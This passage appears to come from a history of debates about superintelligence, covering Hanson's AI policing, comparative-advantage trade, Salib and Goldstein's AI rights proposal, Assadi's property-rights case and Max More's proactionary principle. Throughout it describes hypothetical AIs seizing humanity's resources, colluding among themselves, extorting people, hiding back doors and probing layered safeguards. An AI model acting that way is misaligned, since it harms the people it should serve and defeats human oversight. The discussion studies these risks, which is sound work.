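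Hanson's police would not help against such a machine, because nobody would know it had committed a crime. Hanson conceded the point the same day. If one "mean super-AI" were far ahead of the rest of the world, he wrote, "we would be at its mercy", as people would be at the mercy of anyone who alone controlled a vastly superior technology. But he thought no AI was likely to be very far ahead of the others, so the AIs could police each other.

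Less than two hours later, Clemmensen gave what was in effect I. J. Good's intelligence explosion as a reason to expect a large lead. He thought an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would need weeks, not decades. He hoped a superintelligence would develop a morality that included preserving people, and was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help bring that about.

The disagreement is about growth rates. Suppose one AI has a six-month lead over its nearest rival. If AIs double their abilities once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, and the rival could help Hanson's police restrain it. If they double every week, the leader is 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as capable, and the police would be far too weak to restrain it.

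Bostrom took up both possibilities on 4 September. If an AI could redesign itself and had access to a nanotechnology laboratory, he wrote, it might win before anyone else knew a contest had begun. If progress were slower, engineers would use its discoveries to build other AIs. But these machines would in effect be its offspring and might inherit its values, and a bad first AI might influence the design of its successors until they tacitly agreed to get rid of people. The same might happen without any plotting by the machine, because a group powerful enough to build the first AI would become more powerful still and would probably put its own values into the later ones.

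Hanson's proposal therefore requires the other AIs to be willing as well as able to act. Human police protect strangers because the public pays them to and because they could be victims themselves. AIs might be strict about theft from one another but have no reason to investigate theft from humans.

### Trading with someone better at everything

Hanson also mentioned mutual need. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task, so a machine that does everything better than people could still need them. The gains depend on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up less of other things to make a given product.

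Suppose an AI and a human can each prove theorems or bake bread:

| | Proofs in an hour | Loaves in an hour | Cost of one loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 1,000 | 500 | 2 proofs |
| **Human** | 1 | 2 | ½ proof |

The AI bakes 250 times as fast as the human, but every loaf it bakes costs it two proofs it could have produced instead. A loaf costs the human only half a proof. Any price between half a proof and two proofs per loaf therefore benefits both. At one proof per loaf, an hour's trade goes as follows:

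1. The human bakes two loaves and sells them to the AI for two proofs. Working alone on proofs, he would have had one, so he gains one.
2. The AI gets two loaves for two proofs. Baking them itself would have cost four, so it gains two.

The human also uses food, land, water and electricity while he works. Suppose the AI could use the resources that sustain him for that hour to produce 100 more proofs. If it seized them, it would gain 100 proofs and lose the two it gains from trade. A better price would not make trade the better option, because even if the human gave the AI his loaves for nothing, it would gain only four proofs.

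Ricardo's theorem shows that trading is better than making everything oneself, assuming that each side keeps what it owns, including its own labour. Because it leaves out the option of robbing the other party, it gives no reason to expect a machine that can easily rob people to trade with them instead.

Yudkowsky (2024) made this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using the example of two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country must work 26 hours and the other 50. With trade, they need only 25 and 45. But this calculation applies only if both countries go on existing. Owners sent horses to the glue factory when the horses' work was no longer worth their hay, and European settlers often wanted Native Americans' land more than they wanted to trade with them.

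Making the AI more capable doesn't make the human safer. If the AI becomes ten times better at both tasks, it still gives up two proofs for each loaf it makes, so it still gains two proofs from an hour's trade. But it can now get 1,000 proofs from the human's resources instead of 100. If it becomes ten times better only at proofs, it gives up 20 proofs for each loaf, and the human's labour becomes ten times as valuable, but so do his resources.

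Trade protects humans only if the AI can't make much use of the resources that keep them alive, or if it would lose more than it gained by taking those resources.

### People who live on what they own

The human baker earns two proofs an hour but uses resources worth 100. If he had to rent them at the price the AI would pay, he couldn't live on his wages. He can live only because he already owns the resources or someone else pays for them.

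Hanson expected something similar for most people. In his article on uploads, he imagined an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to make a copy of herself. The copy would need a loan to buy its hardware, but if it could repay the loan and still have a life worth living, the lawyer might make it. Even a few such lawyers would keep making copies until wages for contract law fell almost to the lowest that any of them would accept. Other lawyers, human or uploaded, would have to match that wage or find different work.

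*Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) modelled the same process for machines in general. At first, computers do the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise because people work alongside more productive machines. Later, as computers get cheaper, they take over most jobs and wages fall. The economy grows much faster, but machine intelligences multiply so quickly that each has less and less to consume.

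People could still become rich, because total wealth would rise and they could own shares in the firms that lent to uploads. Hanson advised readers to spread their savings widely and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He was still hopeful about human owners years later. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on EconLib that he and Hanson had agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but that the few remaining humans might well keep a high standard of living.

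In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's article on uploads as a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson then argued by email in 2006, in an exchange published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes owned shares in mutual funds, but he doubted they would protect him in a world where political elites answered to nobody. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, and strong regulation to slow the transition if it came quickly.

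Hanson replied that he had been forecasting this outcome, not recommending it. He argued that once uploads were cheap, most people's labour would be worth little, and only extremely strict limits on copying could keep uploads' wages high. He also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. The uploads with the most copies would be the poorest as individuals but the most successful as families, and ordinary humans would have much higher incomes than any of them.

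Hanson was right that "the poor" would be hard to define, but this doesn't answer Hughes's worry about power. Under Hanson's forecast, people who own only their labour would be destitute unless somebody supported them. Property owners would be safe only as long as courts, governments and whoever did the work kept honouring their claims.

In the Epoch AI essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the author guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within a century, because land and energy will eventually limit what an economy can produce. He adds that people could still live well on income from other sources.

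### Contracts with machines

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, made the argument from trade more formal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They assume that advanced AIs will have goals their owners don't want. The law now treats an AI as property, so its owner may retrain or delete it at will. Threatening to punish such an AI for rebelling accomplishes little, since it already expects to lose everything.

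They represent the situation with these payoffs, in arbitrary units of value:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Both would have done better under peace.

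Promising not to delete AIs might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans still exploit AIs but treat them better. An AI will obey if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans will prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone if they keep more than 3,000. If there is 5,000 to divide, humans could give the AI 1,500 and keep 3,500, but no split of 3,999 satisfies both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every concession reduces the humans' payoff and they would gain by breaking their word.

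Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. They don't expect a treaty against exterminating each other to work, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce an agreement to swap, for example, computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

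That result depends on how much the parties value the future. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less to them than the one before, the total never rises above 3,000, however long they trade, and attacking is still the better choice. Salib and Goldstein mention discounting in a footnote but say it would generally just require more exchanges. Frequent trade does reduce the problem, since a party that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would prefer peace if it made more than about 85 exchanges a year.

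More seriously, the model treats the spoils of war as a fixed sum while the gains from trade accumulate, but land and sunlight also produce something every year. In the bread example, trade brings the AI two proofs an hour indefinitely, while the seized resources would bring it 100 an hour. Its reason to seize them therefore grows stronger the longer it expects to live.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that whether an AI would trade with people depends on what it is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may prefer to hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live and it can pay them with things it can easily produce. If it is short of energy, people compete with it by staying alive, and they write that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans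 starve in the dark".

The scarce resource can change, however. An AI short of chips has reason to build more, and chip factories and data centres use land, water and electricity. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might invent fusion reactors, which would relieve an energy shortage and make chips the scarce resource again. People would be safe only some of the time, and a single dangerous period might be enough to kill them.

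Salib and Goldstein cite studies of human conflict as evidence that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the claim that commerce can restrain groups with a history of hostility. But Hindus and Muslims, like Israelis and Palestinians, have roughly equal abilities and can do each other serious harm, so the studies provide little evidence about trade between people and a superintelligence.

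The cost of fighting also protects the weaker side, though it may not protect much of its property. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99 per cent, it could expect about 79 per cent from fighting, and humans could keep at most 21. If it could also win while destroying only 1 per cent of resources, humans could keep at most 2. Peace might therefore remain the rational choice for both sides even as humans' share shrank.

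They admit that rights would not protect people from an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no need for human work. If the first AI is like that, "we are dead either way". They think rights would help with AIs of moderate power, which threaten people but still have something to lose. Because such an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful, they would forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt the AIs much more than it would hurt people.

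Enforcing those laws would require people to notice violations by machines smarter than they are. Rights can make peace the better outcome for both sides, but each side must still believe that the other will choose peace, because even with perfect enforcement, a side that expects to be attacked does best to attack.

When an earlier version of *AI rights for human safety* appeared in 2024, a reader asked on LessWrong whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. If they don't, people could lose almost everything without anyone breaking the law. Suppose AIs begin with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30 per cent a year while people's grows by 5 per cent. After 22 years, the AIs would own half of the world's wealth. People would be richer than before,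 but they would have less influence over the laws that protected their property.

### Owners who produce nothing

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argued in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that people could be safe even after their labour became worthless. He expects AIs that own property to protect everyone's property, including that of people who live entirely on rents and dividends. He refers readers to Hanson's 2009 essay "Prefer Law to Values", and his main argument resembles Hanson's about short people and tall people.

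Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Owners would wonder whether they were next, and people would stop working and investing. Similarly, an AI that helped to rob humans would have to fear that other AIs would one day rob it. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips might prefer to earn money and buy them if a revolution was risky.

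Assadi's historical evidence comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he told the AI researcher Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The First World War and a civil war caused some of this damage. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the peasants and managers who kept the economy running. Their failure shows that robbing productive people is dangerous, but Assadi needs to show that robbing unproductive people is dangerous too.

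Filan raised this problem in the interview, suggesting that AIs could adopt a rule that only those who do useful work keep their property. Assadi replied that the AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, and the least capable kind still has work. If it lets the others rob humans for being useless, it establishes a rule that they can later use against it. It might therefore go on strike, or threaten to destroy its own data centre to leave nothing to steal.

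This is Assadi's best argument because it gives some AIs a selfish reason to defend people. It works only if AIs expect to become obsolete and can't prevent it. Filan suggested that engineers might make AIs easy to upgrade, and then the weaker ones could keep up. The strongest AIs might also kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers, something a human conqueror can't do with the people he conquers.

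Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that AIs would respect property rights only among themselves. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a farmer's neighbours don't consider him a thief for taking eggs from his hen, and still trust him with their own property. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking everything people own, without giving any AI reason to feel less secure.

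History gives them considerable support. Slaveholders in the American South carefully protected their own property while denying slaves the right to own any. Assadi himself discusses the removal of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, and argues that it was a damaging mistake because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. But white farmers did not conclude that the government would take their farms next. Trust fell mostly among people who had reason to think they were in the same position as the Cherokees.

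Assadi replies that AIs might not think of themselves as one group. Many kinds of AI could work alongside people in companies, so a conflict might be between mixed groups of humans and AIs rather than between humans and machines. Denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and machines more obvious, and he notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people, as in Haiti in 1804. For the same reason, Hanson had wanted AIs to be free and to belong to different nations and corporations.

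The two sides also disagree about how well AIs could cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that they were honest, or jointly build another AI that both could trust, and that people would be too slow and unskilled to take part. Assadi thinks this overestimates what AIs will be able to detect, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built machine. He accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but argues that this need not put people in danger, since a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon even though Amazon is far better organised.

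The ice-cream seller is a weaker example than he appears, because a state that Amazon doesn't control protects him and he has the same vote as any Amazon shareholder. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the important decisions to mice. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power despite the laws. Unlike mice, people can understand a contract and complain if someone breaks it, but that helps them only if somebody stronger is willing to enforce it.

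Yudkowsky also rejected the hope, which Kurzweil raised in 2005, that machines would spare the Earth because it is a small part of the solar system. He calculated that a machine that captured all the Sun's energy would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, though that is about the same fraction of his wealth.

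Assadi agrees that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, because it would no longer need to reassure anyone. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion from software improvements alone at 5 to 10 per cent. For that to happen, each doubling of total research effort would have to more than double the efficiency of the software, without new chips or much new data from outside. He also concedes that sudden contact between very unequal societies has ended in near-total dispossession, as it did for the Aboriginal people of Tasmania after British colonisation. Arguments about policing and property still depend on how fast the leading AI would pull ahead, as they did in Hanson's exchange with Bostrom and Clemmensen thirty years earlier.

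Filan also asked why a company would spend heavily on training an AI that could then keep its own wages. Assadi answered that the company could train the AI to want to hand them over, or that the law could give the company a share. He thinks giving AIs rights would therefore encourage companies to learn to control what their AIs want. Filan objected that a company able to do this could also make its AI leave people alone, whether or not the AI owned property. Assadi agreed that rights would then add little at first, but he expects values to drift as AIs build later generations of AIs, and wants property law in place before that happens.

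## Extropian optimism and the proactionary principle

Yudkowsky, Moravec, Kurzweil and Hanson each gave reasons to expect a good outcome from superintelligent machines. Max More was as well known for optimism as any of them, but his mostly took the form of advice on how to face the future and organise society. He gave this advice in the Extropian Principles, which he kept revising between the early 1990s and 2003. He did not predict that machines would be kind, and in 1996 he warned the Extropians list that they might not be.

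### Optimism as a way of acting

More first wrote about "dynamic optimism" in a 1990 essay. In the 1995 version of the principles, he defined it as "a rational, action-based optimism" that avoids both blind faith and stagnant pessimism. A dynamic optimist admits that problems exist, assumes they can be solved and works on them. More renamed the idea "practical optimism" in 1998, and *Principles of Extropy* (More 2003) also called it "proaction".

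Such optimism can be self-fulfilling. A biologist who thinks ageing is curable is more likely to look for a cure than one who doesn't. But optimism helps only where the result depends on people's efforts, and once a superintelligence is running, its makers' optimism has no effect on its goals.

More distinguished optimism from faith in a better future, which he defined as confidence that an external force, "whether God, State, or extraterrestrials", will solve people's problems. He thought such faith made people passive by promising progress "as a gift bestowed on us by superior forces". Yudkowsky expressed a similar hope in November 1996, that the Powers would upload and upgrade everybody. By More's standard, someone who simply waits for a benevolent superintelligence is not an optimist.

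The principles did include some forecasts. In 1995 More wrote that the coming decades would bring changes "that we can use to vastly expand our opportunities". In 1998 he revised this to changes "that will vastly expand our opportunities", which no longer leaves the result up to people. Both versions listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that would bring these changes. But his only prediction about relations between people and intelligent technology was that they would evolve together and finally merge, as Kurzweil also came to argue. By 1998 he had dropped the Singularity from the principles.

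The principles present benevolence as a virtue for extropians. More described it as a disposition to be helpful rather than a duty to sacrifice one's own interests, and he recommended it partly because other people tend to return it. That reason would matter little to a machine that had nothing to gain from people's goodwill.

### Order without a planner

This attitude came with a policy of "spontaneous order", meaning order that arises from many separate choices without anyone planning it, as market prices do. The August 1992 version of the principles, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, already included it. In 1995 More described evolution, ecosystems, brains and markets as examples of spontaneous order, and wrote that people were moving beyond democracy towards a system of power shared among autonomous agents. In 1998 he replaced the heading with "open society", the philosopher Karl Popper's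 phrase. He still preferred voluntary exchange to central control, but gave more space to free speech, criticism and the rule of law.

He argued that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy and society. In 1998 he added that such a society is "composed of other individuals like themselves". This addition shows why the argument is weaker when applied to superintelligence. Planners fail partly because the people they plan for are as clever as they are and keep doing things the plan didn't allow for. A superintelligence governing humans would have less of this trouble.

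Spontaneous order also does not protect everyone who takes part in it. Firms go bankrupt in markets, and species go extinct through evolution. An admirer of both processes can accept these losses because something better usually takes the loser's place, but people who might be the losers need a further safeguard. Max More opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", and a single dominant superintelligence would be one, but he did not explain in the principles how an open society could stop it from arising.

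### More's warning of August 1996

On 26 August 1996 Anders Sandberg suggested on the Extropians list that people and intelligent machines would probably occupy different niches, and so would not compete for everything. More replied that there might be a period when both were "very much in the same space". He thought engineers would probably develop superintelligence before really good robots. The machines would then share the computer networks that people used for crucial functions. People would be in a strong position if the machines needed them for physical work, but the machines could still exert "massive extortionary power, if they were so inclined". He therefore thought it important for researchers to consider which values and motivations they were building in.

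Hanson answered that laws and institutions mattered more than values. Sandberg agreed with More the next day, but thought the right values might be hard to code. He liked the novelist David Brin's idea that people might raise an AI somewhat like a child so that it acquired human values.

In a second message that day, More rejected Moravec's consolation that people could live on through their mechanical heirs. Another subscriber had asked whether someone who invented an algorithm crucial to humanity's replacements would rather survive through his genes or his ideas. "NEITHER!" More answered. He himself wanted to survive, and wrote, "I delight in advanced technology, but have no interest in self-sacrifice." He would encourage researchers to give AIs values that made them less likely to destroy humans or disregard their interests, but he would much rather support systems that augmented human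 intelligence, "so we don't get left behind". He also recommended a frightening novel about AI, hoping it might give "the AI-at-any-cost folks" second thoughts.

These messages came almost three months before Yudkowsky announced that the Powers would work out ethics for themselves, so the founder of the movement was not relying on that argument. Bostrom later wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", and named the extinction of intelligent life as a possible result of misused technology.

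But More was not very alarmed. He expected most research to go into specialised systems for jobs such as air traffic control and drug discovery, because "that's where the money lies", and he saw much less commercial interest in a humanlike intelligence. He was wrong about commercial interest, since the largest AI companies now compete to sell general-purpose models. He foresaw that once the components existed, someone would put them together just to show it could be done. He said nothing about how to build in the right values, or what to do if a researcher refused to do so.

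### Bill Joy and the case for giving up research

The best-known challenge to this outlook came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998, and an early copy of part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had persuaded him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime. He had also read Moravec, who saw such robots as humanity's heirs, but Joy saw them as superior competitors, which species rarely survive encountering.

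Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, such as a designed germ or a microscopic robot, could copy themselves, unlike a bomb. Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but he expected these technologies to require mainly knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. As precedent, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He wanted inspections to verify compliance and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse such work.

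More replied that year in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that relinquishment would not work, because no authority could stop research everywhere and the least scrupulous people would continue it. He also thought it would be wrong, because it would deny people relief from disease and ageing. More (2006) repeated the practical argument about nanotechnology, remarking that nobody would submit a terrorist device to the Food and Drug Administration for approval. He added that global regulation could impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone.

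The history of biological weapons lends some support to More's view. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. But a ban can be useful even if some people evade it. Evaders must work in secret, with fewer colleagues, and if the ban slows dangerous work by ten years, researchers have that time to develop defences.

Kurzweil partly agreed with Joy. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. But he accepted "fine-grained relinquishment", such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote together in The New York Times to condemn the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil expected people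 to defend themselves against dangerous replicators much as they do against computer viruses, by developing countermeasures as threats appear. He did not think any such defence would be reliable against strong AI, so his reply to Joy was weakest on robots, the subject of Joy's title.

### The proactionary principle

More's fullest answer to people like Joy was the proactionary principle, a rule for making decisions. It came out of the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference that the Extropy Institute held in 2004, with Kurzweil as one of the keynote participants. More wrote it to replace the precautionary principle, which governments use, on their own and through treaties, to decide whether to allow activities that might harm health or the environment.

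The precautionary principle has no single wording, and More quoted two influential versions in *The Proactionary Principle*. The Wingspread declaration calls for precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Under the milder Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

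More's first draft had seven clauses. The version of July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), announces nine and then lists ten:

| Clause | Proactionary principle | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedom to innovate** | Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof | Wingspread: whoever proposes the activity bears it |
| **Objectivity** | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Both wordings: act without waiting for full scientific proof |
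| **Comprehensiveness** | Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities | Rio: precautions must be cost-effective |
| **Openness** | Consider everyone affected and accept their input | Wingspread: include everyone who may be affected |
| **Simplicity** | Use methods no more complex than necessary | No equivalent |
| **Triage** | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Both wordings: unproven threats can justify action |
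| **Symmetrical treatment** | Judge natural and technological risks alike | Wingspread: concerned with harm from human activities |
| **Proportionality** | Restrict only what is both significantly probable and severe, allow for people's ability to adapt, and match the restriction to the harm | Wingspread: any threat of harm is enough. Rio: it must be serious or irreversible |
| **Prioritisation** | Put intelligent life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, likelier threats before less likely ones, and irreversible harm before passing harm | Rio: singles out serious or irreversible damage |
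| **Renewal** | Arrange in advance to revisit the decision | No equivalent |

That November, More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, asked for comments on an "almost-final" version. He had merged triage into prioritisation and added a clause on respecting tradeoffs, which would let people weigh risks by their own values wherever feasible. This works for an experimental drug, which each patient can take or refuse, but superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would never have accepted it.

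The two principles have more in common than More suggested. The Wingspread declaration also requires an open process that includes the people affected, and an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action. More left those sentences out of his quotation but made the same demands in his own clauses. The principles differ mainly on who must prove their case and what to do about harm that is possible but unproven.

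More accused the precautionary principle of assuming the worst about new technology while ignoring its benefits, natural dangers and the harm that regulation can do. This criticism is fair to a third wording, given without a named source, that would forbid every new technology until someone proved it harmless. It is less fair to the Rio wording, since a regulator can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without counting its costs. But More's most important point applies to any version of the principle. Like a new product, a delay can kill people, for example by keeping a medicine from patients who need it.

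Instead of prohibition, More preferred to let people go ahead, then compensate anyone they harmed and repair the damage. He thought people learned this way, and that societies that stopped experimenting would get worse at making decisions. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe policymakers as caught between advocates of these two approaches, some wanting to act and fix problems along the way and others wanting to resolve the problems before acting.

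### Harm that nobody can repair

People can be compensated for a harm, or learn from it, only if they survive it. Suppose ten projects each have a 98 per cent chance of bringing great benefits and a 2 per cent chance of a loss from which humanity never recovers. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 35 projects, it is just over half.

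The clause on prioritisation addresses this case most directly, because it ranks irreversible harm above temporary harm. But it also ranks immediate threats above distant ones and likelier threats above less likely ones, and a 2 per cent chance of a future catastrophe could rank low on both counts. More did not assign weights to these criteria. The clause also gives "human and other intelligent life" the same priority, so it offers no guidance if the interests of people and intelligent machines conflict.

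The proportionality clause also helps, because nobody can adapt to extinction, so the allowance for adaptation would be zero and the harm would count in full. But the clause permits restrictions only when the probability is "significant", and a review panel might reasonably decide that 2 per cent is not significant. If it approved ten such projects, it would have accepted a combined risk of 18 per cent without ever considering the total. A panel could avoid this mistake under the comprehensiveness clause, which requires it to consider widely distributed and follow-on effects and, in the November version, how one factor interacts with others. To keep the total risk from ten projects below 1 per cent, it would have to limit each to about 0.1 per cent.

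Other clauses make such a restriction harder. Human extinction by machines will remain a hypothetical threat until it happens, so under triage it ranks behind every known disease. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict the project, and they can't get that proof from experience in time. If a panel begins by thinking it equally likely that every project carries a 2 per cent risk or that none does, then after nine projects have gone well it should still put the chance that the risk is real at about 45 per cent. If the tenth failed, nobody would be left to learn from it or to keep a promise to revisit the decision.

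More also wanted decision makers to favour measures with the highest expected value, which could justify stopping a project altogether. With these odds, a project is worth the gamble only if the loss is less than 49 times the benefit (98 divided by 2). Many people would say extinction is far worse than that. The proactionary principle therefore doesn't require anyone to allow a dangerous superintelligence. Under the principle, the decision depends on estimates of probability and value, and the builders get the benefit of the doubt.

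In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) raised the problem of irreparable harm directly with More, in response to an essay in which More set "existential opportunity" against existential risk. Wood agreed that regulators should tolerate mistakes that cause local harm, because people learn from them, but he wanted a different approach where a mistake could bring global ruin.

Wood also criticised the way More had estimated the danger. Following the writer Rohit Krishnan, More had listed eight conditions that must all hold before AI destroys humanity, such as that it is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Multiplying eight probabilities gives a small number even when each one is large. If each is 50 per cent, the product is 0.4 per cent. But the conditions are probably not independent, since a machine that is good at improving itself is also likely to be hard to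 control. Wood objected that AI could lead to catastrophe in many separate ways, including design flaws, hacking and unforeseen interactions between systems, so the probabilities should be added. (Simple addition slightly overstates the total when more than one of these could happen, but it is close when each is small.)

More replied under Wood's article that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had instead presented his own list of obstacles to disaster. He accepted that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but still thought his approach mostly right for AI doom specifically. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible without safety measures, and pointed out that he had called for developers and users to be liable for harm under existing law. He opposed a central department of AI, arguing that regulators respond to their own incentives and that industries often capture them.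 He cited the American nuclear regulator as a classic example of harmful regulation.

That is a good reason to choose the agency carefully. But liability deters a company only if someone survives to sue it, so More's preferred remedy fails in the case that worried Wood.

### More's views in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 More began a series on the Singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In the June essay he argued that economics and other non-technical factors would slow the practical effects of AI. In August he asked whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which they could predict nothing. He was now at least willing to discuss avoiding an intelligence explosion, and had moved some way from the "Forward! Upward! Outward!" of his principles.

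Around November he attacked two analogies used to argue for a pause: physicists checking, before the first nuclear test, whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and governments agreeing in the 1980s to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* page quotes his objection that both cases involved small, controllable systems and quantifiable risks, whereas AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain". These differences make a pause harder to enforce but no less necessary. If nobody can quantify the risk, nobody can make the explicit forecasts that the proactionary principle requires.

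More debated the matter with Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Vita-More on 9 January 2026, in an unmoderated online discussion that Kurzweil helped to introduce. On her Human+ AI Project page, Vita-More accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as inevitable. Yudkowsky did take the extreme position that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. He blamed "black box" techniques, which produce systems that their makers don't understand. But the case for caution doesn't require certainty, since a person who put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could reject Yudkowsky's forecast and still support a pause.

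Max More found Yudkowsky's scenarios compelling as stories but not as proof, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording. He asked why many AIs with different training and starting points would all turn against people. Clemmensen had given one possible reason in 1996, that machines with very different goals could all need the same resources. More also doubted that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence, arguing that they were running short of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. Later that year, AI models solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which made his remark about novelty out of date. In *A conversation with Max More*, an undated conversation with Prisco, another old member of the list, More had likewise become more cautious about how soon to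 expect results, and predicted that people would adopt the technology slowly.

He also argued, as he had against Joy, that refusing to build harms people, because everyone is dying of ageing and a superintelligence might cure it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Even if a superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it was switched on, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die waiting, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. An 80-year-old man, who has about a 6 per cent chance of dying within the year, might reasonably accept a much bigger risk than his grandchildren should. Anyone who also counts future generations has reason to wait even longer.

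Sandberg took a position between the two. He thought people could never prove a complex AI perfectly safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If three independent safeguards each stop 90 per cent of failures, only one failure in a thousand gets through. But a machine cleverer than its guards could search for the places where the holes line up. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

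Vita-More asked what Yudkowsky would do about countries that built AI despite an agreement. He imagined the United States and China bombing such a country's data centres. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Max More thought that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent the development of AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. Yudkowsky said the participants disagreed about facts, not values. This is only partly true, because two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much freedom to give up for a given gain in safety.

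Stellar Moments reports that Yudkowsky now places "some hope" in enhancing people, which brings him close on this point to More, who preferred augmenting people in 1996. Yudkowsky suggested that a hundred very cautious uploads could modify one of their number, check what had changed, and proceed step by step towards superintelligence. He argued that many humans start out friendly, and that observers can tell whether they have made such a person smarter. But in his view, observers cannot tell from an immature AI's good behaviour whether it will still be on their side once it is far more intelligent than they are.

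## Vinge's doubts about predicting or confining a superintelligence

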